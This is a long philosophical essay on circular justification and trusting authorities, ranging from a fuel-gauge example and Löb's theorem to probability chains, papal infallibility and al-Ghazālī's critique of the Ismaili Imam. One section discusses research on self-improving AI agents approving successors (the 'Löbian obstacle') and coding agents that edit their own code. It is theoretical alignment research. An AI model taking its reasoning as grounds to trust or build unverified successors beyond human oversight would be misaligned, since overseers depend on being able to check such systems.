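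It is hard to say at which step Roxanne went wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that we cannot accept her early steps and reject the later ones. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly suspend judgement about whether the gauge is right. If she is justified in believing that it was right every day, she can hardly suspend judgement about whether it is reliable. Barnett concludes that the mistake comes at step 2, where she believed the gauge without already having some reason to think it reliable. If this is correct, it is a serious objection to default trust.

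The philosopher Crispin Wright offered a way to keep both default trust and Barnett's conclusion. He held that people must be entitled to take their senses to be reliable before they can form justified beliefs with them, but that they don't need evidence for this entitlement. On this view, if Roxanne may believe the gauge on the first morning, she may already assume that it works, and her notebook adds no support for that assumption. This seems the most sensible account of the case, and it lets a person trust a source from the start but not increase that trust by repeating the source's reports.

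Duncan Pritchard pointed out a weakness in Wright's entitlement. Wright argued for it mainly on the grounds that inquiry would be paralysed without it. That is a good practical reason to assume that the senses are reliable, but it doesn't make it any more likely that they are. Drivers don't need this kind of entitlement, because they have ordinary evidence that manufacturers test their gauges and that few cars run dry while the needle shows "full". The townspeople would need comparable evidence about their adviser, from a source other than her answers.

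### When is circular support harmless?

The American philosopher William Alston named this kind of reasoning in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) and partly defended it. He asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am using my own senses. I could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs, or at whatever instrument reads them. Every test of the senses eventually depends on someone's senses.

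Suppose somebody checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs in this way, finds that 97 per cent are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. His argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because the premises are all about goldfinches and trees and the conclusion isn't one of them. But he would have no right to assert those premises unless perception were reliable, and he relies on this in practice whether or not he has thought about it. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from it. Memory and reasoning are probably basic too.

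Alston claimed that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that a person is justified in believing what he seems to see as long as he has no strong reason against it. Then he can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch without ever having considered whether perception is reliable. From many such beliefs, he can conclude that it is. A critic may insist that he needs a justified belief in the reliability of perception from the outset. Alston replied that this demand leads to an endless regress. If seeing the bird isn't enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then seeing it together with that belief shouldn't be enough without a further belief that this combination is reliable. At some point, meeting a condition has to be enough, without also having to show that the condition is a good one. "But if at some point, why not at the outset?" Kumārila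 had asked much the same question about cognitions.

This defence works only if a belief can be justified even when the person who holds it can't show that it is. Alston accepted that nobody can show that all his beliefs are justified, because each demonstration uses beliefs that need a demonstration of their own. He compared a demonstration to a rope. You can tie down any belief as securely as you like, but you can't also tie down every rope you use. He also accepted that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts its conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too.

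Alston's defence proves too much if people apply it to every source. He saw this himself, and wrote in a 1993 book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it offers "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can also say that if crystal balls are reliable, he can show it from their record. An argument that can be made equally well for every source doesn't help people learn which ones deserve trust.

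Alston's reason for trusting the senses anyway was practical: people could stop relying on perception only with extreme difficulty, if at all, and any replacement would be no better proven. He later dropped this argument, but it marks a difference between perception and an adviser. Nobody can examine perception without relying on it, whereas people in the next town mend their bridges without ever having consulted the adviser. If she also pronounces on the next life, nobody can check those answers by other means, and her defenders might say that she is therefore a basic source on that subject. But people can live without believing her about it, so Alston's reason for trusting the senses doesn't apply to her answers there.

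Michael Bergmann instead distinguished harmless from harmful circularity by whether the person has doubts. Suppose a man believes his colour vision is faulty, or has considered the question and can't decide. He is then no longer justified in believing that the door is green, and he can't restore the justification by looking at a hundred doors and noting that he saw each one correctly. If no such doubt has arisen, Bergmann thought the circular reasoning could be harmless. According to the abstract of *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), a critical reply, he also thought people don't have such doubts about their faculties.

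Bergmann may be right that circular support for our faculties can be harmless, but people have disputed the infallibility of churches for centuries. Knott was writing for readers who doubted Rome or lived among people who did. On Bergmann's own account, then, circular support for a disputed authority is harmful.

Bergmann's distinction doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's notebook, because she never doubted her gauge. She had no idea whether it was reliable. The distinction also oddly favors people who never ask whether their source is reliable. Suppose two townsmen keep the same record of the adviser's answers, and both use her word to mark them correct. One has wondered whether she is reliable and the other hasn't. On Bergmann's account, the first man may not rely on the record but the second might be allowed to, even though it is equally bad evidence for both.

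### Tests that a source can fail

A simpler explanation is that Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion if her gauge had been broken. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick held, roughly, that a person knows something only if he would not have believed it had it been false. This condition rules out the notebook, but it is too strict. A woman who posted a letter last week may well know that it has arrived, even though she would still believe so if it had fallen behind a sorting machine.

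Titelbaum puts the condition on the investigation instead of the belief. He revives an old principle that an investigation can't support a conclusion if it had no chance of counting against it. He calls an inquiry "no-lose" if a person starts without justification for a claim, knows that nothing he finds will justify him in denying it, and knows that he will end up justified in believing it if it is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification is incompatible with such inquiries, apart from a few odd cases involving memory loss.

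His example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a great seducer. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a seducer and convincingly invented if he isn't. The penalty for disobedience is death, and some nobles who know the truth are there to expose him. Giacomo talks all evening about broken hearts, and every word happens to be true. The king still can't tell whether the rumour is true, because he had arranged to hear the same kind of stories either way.

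However, a source can be tested using only its own answers, and it might fail. The most common test is to look for contradictions. If the adviser says on Monday that the old bridge is safe for carts and on Tuesday that it never was, at least one answer is false. If the listener understood her both times, he can conclude from this contradiction alone that she is not infallible, without inspecting the bridge. Newman used this test on popes and councils.

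Barnett uses a puzzle to show how much such a test can do. On an island, knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond, a visitor, asks an islander whether he is a knight. A knight will say yes, and so will a knave, because the correct answer for him is no. A fool will say yes half the time.

Suppose Raymond first thinks the three kinds equally likely. After one yes, the chance that the man is a knight rises from a third to two-fifths, and so does the chance that he is a knave. After ten yeses to the same question, the chance that he is a fool falls to about 1 in 2,000, so Raymond can be almost sure that the man isn't guessing. But he still can't tell whether the man is always right or always wrong, and repeating the question won't help. He could find out at once by asking whether two and two make four, because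 he knows the answer without the islander's help.

Consistency is therefore evidence against random error but not against systematic error. A clock that is always ten minutes slow gives consistent but wrong readings. Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight. If our eyes erred at random, we would soon notice that the things we saw didn't fit together, but if their errors were regular, we might never find out.

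The value of the test also depends on how easily a bad source would fail it. The abstract of *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts a witness who merely says that he is reliable with one who gives a rich body of testimony, and argues that a critical listener can properly use the second witness's testimony to judge him. Courts rely on this when a barrister asks about the same evening from a dozen directions. A liar has many chances to slip, so a witness who gets through is somewhat more credible. An adviser who gives one-word verdicts on unrelated questions has few chances to contradict herself, so her consistency is weak evidence that she is reliable. Consistency is also much easier for an adviser who looks up her earlier answers before she speaks.

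Her defenders can also spoil the test by saying, whenever she seems to contradict herself, that she meant something different the first time. Her record of consistency will then be perfect whatever she says, just as Roxanne's gauge has a perfect record of accuracy whatever it reads. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what would count as a contradiction.

### What arithmetic can prove about itself

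In mathematics, we can work out exactly how far a source can support its own reliability. A formal theory consists of starting statements, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is therefore close to infallibility. A sound theory must be consistent, because a statement and its denial can't both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

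In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to represent statements and proofs by numbers, so that "theory T proves S" becomes a statement about numbers that T itself can express. Mathematicians can therefore ask whether T proves statements of the form "if T proves S, then S". This is a guarantee that T's proof of S, if there is one, can be trusted. T is sound if every such guarantee is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove very few of them. Writing □S for "T proves S", his theorem is:

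If T proves (□S → S), then T proves S.

T can thus prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it already proves S. The guarantee then adds nothing, because it follows from S alone. A participant in the online discussion *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* called these cases a trivial class.

The easiest proof starts from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states that no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. ("Axiomatizable" means roughly that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms.) For such a theory T, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly if T does not prove G. If T did prove G, T would also prove that G is provable in T, because checking a proof is only a calculation. But G amounts to a denial of this, so T would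 be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, which means that G is true. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove G, which only an inconsistent T does.

Löb's theorem then takes six steps, which follow the proof in PlanetMath's *Löb's theorem*:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S".
2. Then T also proves the same thing turned round, "if S is false, T does not prove S".
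3. Make a new theory, T*, by adding "S is false" to T's axioms. T* proves that T does not prove S.
4. If T does not prove S, then adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. T* can prove this simple fact as well, so T* proves that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent.
6. So adding "S is false" to T does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, wrote out a proof of the theorem that a computer can check.

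A proof of T's soundness would have to include the guarantee "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T proved this guarantee, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1, which no consistent theory of arithmetic does. So no consistent theory with the strength of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own soundness.

Such a proof would have been worthless anyway. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. In the town, a true adviser and a fraud would both say that they can be trusted, but among theories of this strength, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. A theory's failure to prove its own soundness is therefore no mark against it, since the best theories fail in the same way.

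Mathematicians also cannot solve the problem by making a theory's own soundness one of its axioms. The theory would then prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the theory proves it. By Löb's theorem, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1.

Adding the soundness of T to T gives a stronger theory, T₁, which proves that T is consistent and is itself sound if T is. But T₁ can't prove its own soundness. That takes T₂, which adds the soundness of T₁, and then T₃, and so on. This is a formal version of Chillingworth's regress, and it is no more reassuring than his. T₁ contains all the axioms of T and some extra ones, so anyone who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt T₁. If T is inconsistent, T₁ is too, so its proof that T is consistent is no evidence that it is.

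The second theory need not be stronger in every respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using methods that were mostly weaker than arithmetic, but he needed one principle that goes beyond it, and people who doubt arithmetic can doubt that principle too. In practice mathematicians trust arithmetic because its axioms seem obviously true and nobody has found a contradiction in it after long use. Neither reason is a proof within arithmetic.

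### Trusting a successor

Researchers trying to prove how self-improving AI systems would behave ran into Löb's theorem. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe. The agent can build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, since a successor it could fully predict would hardly be more capable. It therefore needs a general reason to think that whatever the successor proves safe will be safe. But that requires T to be sound for statements about safety, which an agent reasoning in T can't prove. The LessWrong reference page *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares returned to it in a 2015 paper on "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself.

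The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, whose soundness T can prove. That successor could only approve a still weaker one, so each generation would accept fewer proofs than the last, although the purpose was to build something better.

The obstacle applies to an agent that demands proof and draws all its conclusions from one fixed theory. People don't trust each other, or their instruments, this way. A woman hiring an engineer looks at the bridges he has built, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop her from concluding that he is probably competent. The obstacle also doesn't apply to the adviser who says that she cannot err. Her statement may be false, and it is poor evidence, but it doesn't commit her to saying that 0 = 1, because she isn't a formal theory, which automatically contains every consequence of its axioms. Roxanne's mistake is different because any gauge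 would have passed her test, while no consistent theory of arithmetic can prove its own soundness.

Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters. One commenter on the post *Seeking Collaborators* thought it important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research that keeps the highest level of the learning algorithm fixed, which might make it easier to show that the system has desirable properties.

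Developers of self-improving systems can also rely on tests instead of proofs, but then they have to ask whether the tests measure the right thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured the versions that did best on programming tests, assuming these would also lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further improvement. Unlike Roxanne's gauge, the agents could have failed their tests, but a good score was still weak evidence of that potential.

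## If the proof is only probable, how much is the authority worth?

People who follow an authority rarely have proof that it cannot err. At best they have evidence that makes its infallibility likely, such as the motives that Chillingworth's opponents called very credible. This raises the questions of whether such evidence must rest on something certain and how firmly a person should believe a source that is probably infallible.

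### Does probability need certainty?

The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) traces his dispute over this with the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, which began in letters in 1930 and ended in 1952. Lewis accepted that all our knowledge of nature is only probable. But he pointed out that a claim is probable in relation to some evidence, and if that evidence is only probable too, it needs evidence of its own. He thought this chain had to stop at a certainty, because otherwise the probability of the original claim would fall to zero.

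His reason was arithmetical. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a college is sound, and a 90 per cent chance that an adviser approved by a sound college is reliable. Lewis would multiply the two and get 81 per cent. If the college's soundness depends in the same way on a royal commission that is 90 per cent likely to be sound, the figure falls to 73 per cent. After fifty steps it is about half of one per cent. Bertrand Russell used the same argument in 1948, apparently without knowing of Lewis's.

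Reichenbach saw that this calculation leaves something out. Even if the college is unsound, the adviser may be reliable. Let q be the claim that she is reliable and A the claim that the college is sound. Let a be the probability of q if A is true, and b the probability of q if A is false. Lewis counted only a × P(A), but the full sum is

P(q) = a × P(A) + b × (1 − P(A)),

which is the same as

P(q) = b + (a − b) × P(A).

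Reichenbach wrote to Russell about the mistake in March 1949, and Russell admitted it within a month. Lewis was harder to persuade. In a reply published in 1952, he doubted that the correction would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could settle at anything but zero. It seemed to Lewis that Reichenbach wanted probabilities to hold each other up by leaning together, but "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat." Reichenbach died the following year, apparently without taking up the challenge.

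Atkinson and Peijnenburg took it up for him. They imagine a bacterium called Barbara, who may or may not have a certain trait. Experiments have shown that a bacterium has the trait 99 per cent of the time if her mother had it and 4 per cent of the time if her mother didn't. So a is 0.99, b is 0.04, and

P(Barbara) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(mother).

The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way. Putting that in gives

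P(Barbara) = 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.95² × P(grandmother).

Each further generation adds a term 0.95 times the previous one and multiplies the unknown probability at the far end by another 0.95. As the line grows, the unknown part approaches zero and the sum of the known terms approaches 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0.8. The general formula is b ÷ (1 − a + b). An endless chain can therefore yield a definite probability well above zero, although nothing in it is certain.

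In a chain of n links, the ancestor at the far end, called the "ground", shifts Barbara's probability away from 0.8 by 0.95ⁿ times the distance between the ground's own probability and 0.8. This factor is about 0.6 at ten links and 0.006 at a hundred. The title *Fading Foundations* refers to this effect. The table gives Barbara's probability when the ground certainly has the trait and when it certainly lacks it. The last column sets b to zero, so that no bacterium can have the trait unless her mother did.

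| Links | Ground has the trait | Ground lacks the trait | Ground has the trait, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Lewis's argument is correct for the last column, where the probability keeps falling towards zero, but he wrongly treated every chain as if it behaved that way.

### What this leaves of the regress

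Chillingworth's regress argument survives because he aimed it at people who demanded infallible faith. With the values above, an endless chain gives a probability of 0.8, and no change to b can raise it to 1 while a is less than 1. If every guarantor completely guarantees the next, a is exactly 1 throughout. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that such an endless chain has no definite value, because the ground never loses its influence and an endless chain has no ground. If b is also zero, all the guarantors are equally likely to be sound, and the chain is equally consistent with all of them being sound and with none being sound. An endless chain of guarantors can therefore do without a first member only if none of them gives a complete guarantee.

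Even the 0.8 is less useful than it looks. It is the share of bacteria that would have the trait in any population that had bred at those rates for long enough, so a biologist would assign that probability to a bacterium without examining its ancestors. Similarly, the traveller could learn from an endless line of colleges and commissions how often bodies of that kind are sound, but not whether to choose this town's adviser or the next town's, since both could have lines with the same rates.

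Fading is also a problem for anyone who values an authority because of its origin. John Sergeant wanted oral tradition to connect his contemporaries to the apostles. Suppose again that each generation has a 99 per cent chance of handing on a doctrine, but also a 4 per cent chance of taking it up if its parents didn't teach it. After sixty generations, the probability that the doctrine is taught is 81 per cent if the apostles taught it and 76 per cent if they didn't, so hearing it taught today is hardly any evidence of what the apostles taught. Atkinson and Peijnenburg welcome fading because it means a belief can be justified without a foundation, but a tradition is supposed to preserve its foundation.

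The chain still needs values for a and b, and somebody has to justify them. In Barbara's case they come from counting bacteria in a laboratory. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that these conditional probabilities connect the chain to the world. They contrast this chain with one in a fairy tale, where the power to turn a prince into a frog passes from mother to daughter and the only evidence about inheritance is in the story. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objected that a conditional probability is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities, so nobody can know it without knowing those first. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Rudolf Carnap, Karl Popper and others have taken conditional probabilities as basic, and that anyone who doubts a conditional probability can ask for a further chain to support it.

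That is a fair answer to the mathematical question, but it doesn't help the townspeople much. The biologist could find out that 99 per cent of daughters take after their mothers because he could see which bacteria had the trait without tracing their ancestry. To find out how often a sound college approves a reliable adviser, the townspeople would have to identify some reliable advisers without asking a college. If they get the figures from the colleges, they are doing what Roxanne did when she used her petrol gauge's readings to check the gauge.

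Small errors in a and b also change the result a lot. If b is 0.02 instead of 0.04, Barbara's probability drops from 0.8 to about 0.67. If we know only that a is between 0.98 and 0.99 and b is between 0.03 and 0.05, the probability could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.83. So Reichenbach was right that probable beliefs don't need to rest on a certain one, but they do need evidence about how they are connected, and the chain itself can't provide it.

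### How far to believe a source that is probably infallible

Chillingworth made much the same mistake as Lewis. He argued that if the Church's infallibility is only very credible, it is "as credible, and no more, perhaps somewhat less" that God revealed its doctrines. He left out the chance that a doctrine is true even though the Church can err.

Suppose the traveller thinks it 90 per cent likely that the adviser is infallible, and that if she isn't, she is right 60 per cent of the time. He asks her whether the miller owns the field behind the mill, about which he has no opinion either way, and she says yes. There is a 90 per cent chance that she is infallible and so right, and a 6 per cent chance (10 per cent × 60 per cent) that she is fallible but right. So he should be 96 per cent confident that the miller owns the field, although he is only 90 per cent confident that she is infallible.

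Someone who has understood the Church's answer should be at least as confident of that answer as he is, after hearing it, of the Church's infallibility. The answer is true if the Church is infallible, and can be true even if it is not. Chillingworth's comparison with a river that cannot rise above its source holds only if a doctrine has no chance of being true unless the Church is infallible. Chillingworth may have thought this of transubstantiation, but he believed in the resurrection without believing in an infallible Church.

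His "somewhat less" is easier to defend, because the listener may have misunderstood. If there is a 5 per cent chance that he did, and what he thinks he heard would then be true half the time, his confidence should fall from 96 to about 94 per cent. It would fall below 90 per cent only if the chance of misunderstanding exceeded about 13 per cent.

Later Protestants repeated the mistake. Sinclair, in *An Essay on Papal Infallibility* (1850), wrote that faith in an arbiter's decisions cannot be greater than faith in the arguments for his infallibility. George Salmon, an Anglican theologian and provost of Trinity College Dublin, says in his published lectures, *The Infallibility of the Church* (1888), that nobody can be more certain of anything the Church teaches than he is that his own private judgment was right to submit to her. His example is an inexperienced woman who inherits an estate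 and hires an agent to run it. As he points out, she may still choose a bad agent. But a bad agent will get some of the rents right, so she can be more confident of a particular rent than of the agent. Sinclair and Salmon could have said instead that an uncertain authority cannot make its answers certain by its word alone. In the traveller's case, a 4 per cent chance of error remains however often the adviser repeats her answer.

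The 60 per cent also needs a justification. In *What Is Infallibility For?*, the philosopher Charlton (2006) imagines a government pamphlet which states that wine counteracts heart disease. He thinks readers have reason to believe this only to the extent that they have reason to think scientists did the research. If the scientists had merely searched old government papers for the same claim, the pamphlet would be worthless. Similarly, a fallible Church that answers new questions by looking up its earlier rulings may deserve much less than 60 per cent.

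On a single question, an adviser who has a 90 per cent chance of being infallible gives the traveller the same confidence as an ordinary adviser, known to be fallible, who is right 96 times in 100. But if he asks ten unrelated questions, again without any opinion of his own, the ordinary adviser has a 66 per cent chance of getting them all right, assuming her errors are independent, while the one who may be infallible has a chance of just over 90 per cent. If he then catches each of them in one mistake, he can trust the ordinary adviser nearly as much as before. He now knows that the other is fallible, however, and the chance that each of her remaining answers is right drops to 60 per cent. Salmon told his students that there could be no more decisive proof that the Church of Rome can err than to show that she has erred.

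Sinclair also objected that Catholics did not agree about who was infallible. Some said the pope, some a general council, some the two together, and some said that even their joint decrees were not infallible until the whole Church had accepted them. A decree that met all these conditions would be infallible on any of the four views. But suppose an inquirer is 90 per cent sure that one of the views is correct and considers each equally likely. A ruling by the pope alone then has only a 22.5 per cent chance of being infallible, and if he thinks a fallible ruling would have a 60 per cent chance of being true, he should be about 69 per cent confident in this one. The First Vatican Council decided in favour of the pope in 1870, but anyone who accepted this on the council's word had to trust the council already.

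### When the answer is hard to believe

Suppose the adviser now tells the traveller that the parish church, which looks five hundred years old, is a copy built by the present mayor's grandfather. Before she spoke, he would have put the chance of this being true at one in a hundred. To see what he should think now, imagine 10,000 claims as unlikely as this one, each put to a different adviser. Of these advisers, 9,000 are infallible and the other 1,000 are right 60 per cent of the time.

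About 100 of the claims are true. Infallible advisers get 90 of these and confirm them all, and fallible advisers get ten and confirm six. The other 9,900 claims are false. Infallible advisers confirm none of them, but fallible advisers get 990 and wrongly confirm 396. Of the 492 claims confirmed altogether, only 96 are true and only 90 were confirmed by an infallible adviser. So the adviser's statement should raise the traveller's estimate that the church is a copy from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, and lower the estimate that she is infallible from 90 per cent to about 18 per cent.

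Working with odds is a quicker way to reach the first figure. The adviser is 24 times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one (0.96 against 0.04), so her confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 24. Even odds become 24 to 1, or 96 per cent, as in the earlier example. Odds of 99 to 1 against become roughly 4 to 1 against. Any claim he thought had more than a 1 in 25 chance of being true becomes more likely than not once she confirms it.

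These figures assume that a fallible adviser makes mistakes about strange claims as often as about ordinary ones. If she would get a strange claim like this wrong only once in a hundred, the traveller should be 91 per cent confident of it and 82 per cent confident that she is infallible. People do reason like this when a sober neighbour tells them something astonishing.

Chillingworth complained in section 156 that his opponents never allowed such evidence to count against the Church. They compared passages of scripture and consulted the original languages, but they had resolved beforehand not to believe anything that conflicted with the Church's infallibility. They would argue that the Church is infallible, so it does not err and therefore does not contradict scripture, however plainly it seems to. They would not make the reverse argument, that the Church contradicts scripture, so it errs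 and is therefore not infallible. Both arguments are valid, and which one a person should accept depends on whether he has better evidence for the infallibility or for the contradiction. When he is certain of neither, he should usually become somewhat less confident of both, as the traveller did. Only someone who starts out completely certain of the infallibility can accept every surprising doctrine without becoming less confident of it.

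Charlton reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He says that the more reason we have to think a particular doctrine is false, the more reason we have to think the Church can err, and that neither the case for infallibility nor the case against the doctrine automatically takes precedence. Similarly, he says, people who argue that God would never break his own laws still have to weigh that argument against any evidence that miracles have happened.

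A Catholic could fairly answer that a reader who sees a contradiction with scripture may have misread scripture, which is a reason not to start as low as one in a hundred. If the reader first gives the Church's doctrine a one in five chance of being true, and thinks of the Church as the traveller thought of the adviser, the Church's word should raise his confidence in the doctrine to about 86 per cent and lower his confidence in its infallibility only from 90 to 80 per cent. Chillingworth objects that his opponents would have sided with the Church whatever they found, not that such a reader would be wrong to side with it.

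In his *Essay*, John Locke extended his rule about assent to claims of revelation. Whatever God has revealed is certainly true, he wrote, but "reason must judge" whether something is a revelation and what its words mean. A person's assent should be no firmer than the evidence on these two points allows. Locke thought that a revelation could properly overrule a merely probable opinion, but not what we clearly know, because we would always be surer that the claim was false than that God had revealed it. The traveller's odds work in a similar way. The adviser's word is enough to reverse a mild doubt, but if she asserts something he has overwhelming reason to reject, he will lose trust in her rather than accept the claim.

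### Salmon and Butler on the pope

Salmon used this kind of reasoning against the papal claims. Catholics appealed to Christ's words to Peter, "on this rock I will build my Church". Like Chillingworth, Salmon objected that readers must first decide by private judgment that the book containing these words is the word of God and that the words refer to the bishop of Rome. If, as Catholic writers insisted, only the Church could settle such questions, the proof was circular.

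William Clifford, a Catholic bishop, replied in the *Fortnightly Review* in 1887 that the Church begins by treating the New Testament books as genuine works by writers of the time, as a historian might, and not as inspired. This avoids the circularity, but it makes the case for infallibility depend on historical evidence, which can be good without being conclusive. Salmon overstated the opposite case when he said that nobody could be absolutely certain without being infallible himself, a claim that Newman had already answered.

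Salmon thought the evidence for the pope's infallibility was very bad. He said that popes had approved decisions everyone now knew to be mistaken, and that each time their defenders found a plausible reason why infallibility had not applied. In his view, Catholics had wanted a guide who would always lead them right, and the pope had not been one.

The English Benedictine B. C. Butler answered Salmon in *The Church and Infallibility* in 1954. Patheos' *Doctrinal Development; St. Cardinal Newman’s Views on Papal Infallibility* reproduces a long extract. Butler mainly objected that Salmon expected the early Church to have recognised the pope's authority almost as clearly as modern Catholics do. He argued that Christianity develops because it is a living thing. Man is by definition a rational animal, but reason is hard to find in a four-day-old baby, and Butler thought the pope's powers may have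 been just as hard to find in the fourth century.

This is a reasonable reply to an argument from silence. If an infallible papacy would have left as few early traces as a fallible one, the lack of traces is no evidence against it. But the early records are then no evidence for it either, so Butler had to find support elsewhere, in the papacy's central place in the growth of a society that he called our only historical link with the origins of Christianity. When Salmon asked why Protestant doctrine might not also be a legitimate development, Butler said that a development has no claim on us if it begins with a violent break from the Catholic past. A Protestant would answer that the break was necessary because the earlier development had gone wrong, and the general idea of development can't settle which of them is right.

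Butler had a stronger case about Newman. Salmon had said that Newman disbelieved the pope's infallibility before 1870 and merely submitted to it afterwards. Patheos' *John Henry Newman on Papal Infallibility Prior to 1870* (2011) collects letters that disprove this. Newman wrote in 1868 that he held the doctrine "not as a certainty, but as a probability", having said the year before that he would not consider it a sin to doubt it. He opposed the proposal to define it because he thought the timing was wrong and disliked the methods of the proposal's supporters. When the council defined it, he accepted it as a dogma.

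For several years, then, Newman was in the traveller's position about the pope's infallibility. He thought it probable, and became certain only when the Church, whose authority he already regarded as certain, declared it. The German church historian Ignaz von Döllinger rejected the same decree because he was convinced that the doctrine was new. He refused to submit, and the Church excommunicated him. Each man's response made sense given what he already believed.

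The council also confined the pope's infallibility to formal definitions of faith or morals. According to the extract from Butler, the English Catholic W. G. Ward had suggested that Pius IX might figuratively be said never to have stopped making infallible pronouncements. Newman had predicted in 1865 that any definition would be "so limited practically that it will leave things as they are." A narrower claim is easier to believe, because fewer papal mistakes can refute it, but it also settles fewer questions. And each time the pope speaks, a believer has to decide whether the statement meets the definition's requirements. If the believer is 90 per cent sure of the doctrine and 80 per cent sure that a particular ruling qualifies, there is a 72 per cent chance that the ruling is infallible. If he thinks a ruling that isn't infallible has a 60 per cent chance of being true, he should be about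 89 per cent confident that this one is true.

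## If people can judge who the guide is, why do they need a guide?

Chillingworth argued that anyone who can weigh the evidence for an infallible Church can also weigh many of the questions the Church is supposed to settle. Muslims had debated this more than five centuries earlier. The Ismailis, a branch of Shi‘i Islam, taught that people need an infallible Imam, a divinely guided leader from the Prophet Muhammad's family, because their own reasoning leads only to disagreement. The Sunni theologian al-Ghazālī (1058–1111) asked how the Ismailis could know this, or recognise the Imam, without reasoning.

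### The Ismaili case for an infallible Imam

According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, the imam Ja‘far al-Ṣādiq, who died in 765, taught that mankind always needs a sinless and infallible imam as its teacher. Ḥasan-i Ṣabbāḥ, who seized the Persian fortress of Alamut in 1090 and founded an Ismaili state there, restated the doctrine more forcefully. Daftary (2024) reports in *Hasan Sabbah* that Ḥasan argued in four propositions that human reason is not enough to know God, and that people therefore need a truthful teacher, who could only be the Ismaili imam of the time. His followers called this *ta‘līm*, or authoritative instruction. Watt points out in the introduction to *The Faith and Practice of Al-Ghazali* that it was also the official ideology of the caliphs in Cairo, the rivals of the caliph in Baghdad.

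In 1094 the caliph in Baghdad commissioned al-Ghazālī to refute the Ismailis, and he wrote *The Infamies (Enormities) of the Batinites*, using a name their enemies had given them. Historians know the Ismaili case largely through opponents like him and later reports. Ḥasan's own treatise, *The Four Chapters*, survives only in fragments that other writers preserved. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Ḡazālī and the Bāṭenīs* adds that al-Ghazālī relied on earlier polemics and named no Ismaili author, and that the Yemeni Ismaili ‘Alī ibn al-Walīd later pointed out many distortions in his book. But al-Ghazālī presented the argument strongly enough that a fellow Sunni complained he had stated it better than the Ismailis could have.

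He set it out in eight premises, which come to this:

1. Questions have one true answer, and people need to know it.
2. They must either work it out for themselves or learn it from someone else.
3. They cannot work it out, because intelligent people reason their way to opposite conclusions.
4. Teachers contradict one another too, so the teacher must be infallible.
5. A wise and just God would not leave the world without such a teacher, or let him hide.
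6. Only one man in the world claims to be this teacher, the ruler of Egypt.
7. So he is the infallible Imam.

Chillingworth later put almost the same argument to Gilbert Sheldon on behalf of Rome. The Ismailis compared step 6 to looking for a scholar in a house. If we know that a scholar is inside, and the house has only one room with one man in it, we need no further proof that he is the scholar.

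Al-Ghazālī replied that there were other claimants. In Gilan, by the Caspian Sea, there was always a man calling himself the Champion of the Truth, who claimed to be infallible and would not sell a cubit of paradise for a hundred dinars. Near Basra, another man claimed to be divine and had about ten thousand followers. Al-Ghazālī also rejected step 5, because he held that God is not obliged to provide a guide.

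Step 3 is harder to dismiss. The Ismailis argued that if my intellect is a reliable judge, then so is my opponent's, and an irrelevant trait such as a longer beard is hardly a reason to prefer mine. They added that people who feel certain now have often felt just as certain of something they later gave up.

### How do you know that he is infallible?

Al-Ghazālī asked the Ismailis how they knew that reasoning was worthless and that the Imam could not err. If they said both claims were self-evident, he could point out that sane people disputed them. If they had worked them out by reasoning, they had used the method they rejected. If the Imam had told them, they still had to explain how they knew he told the truth.

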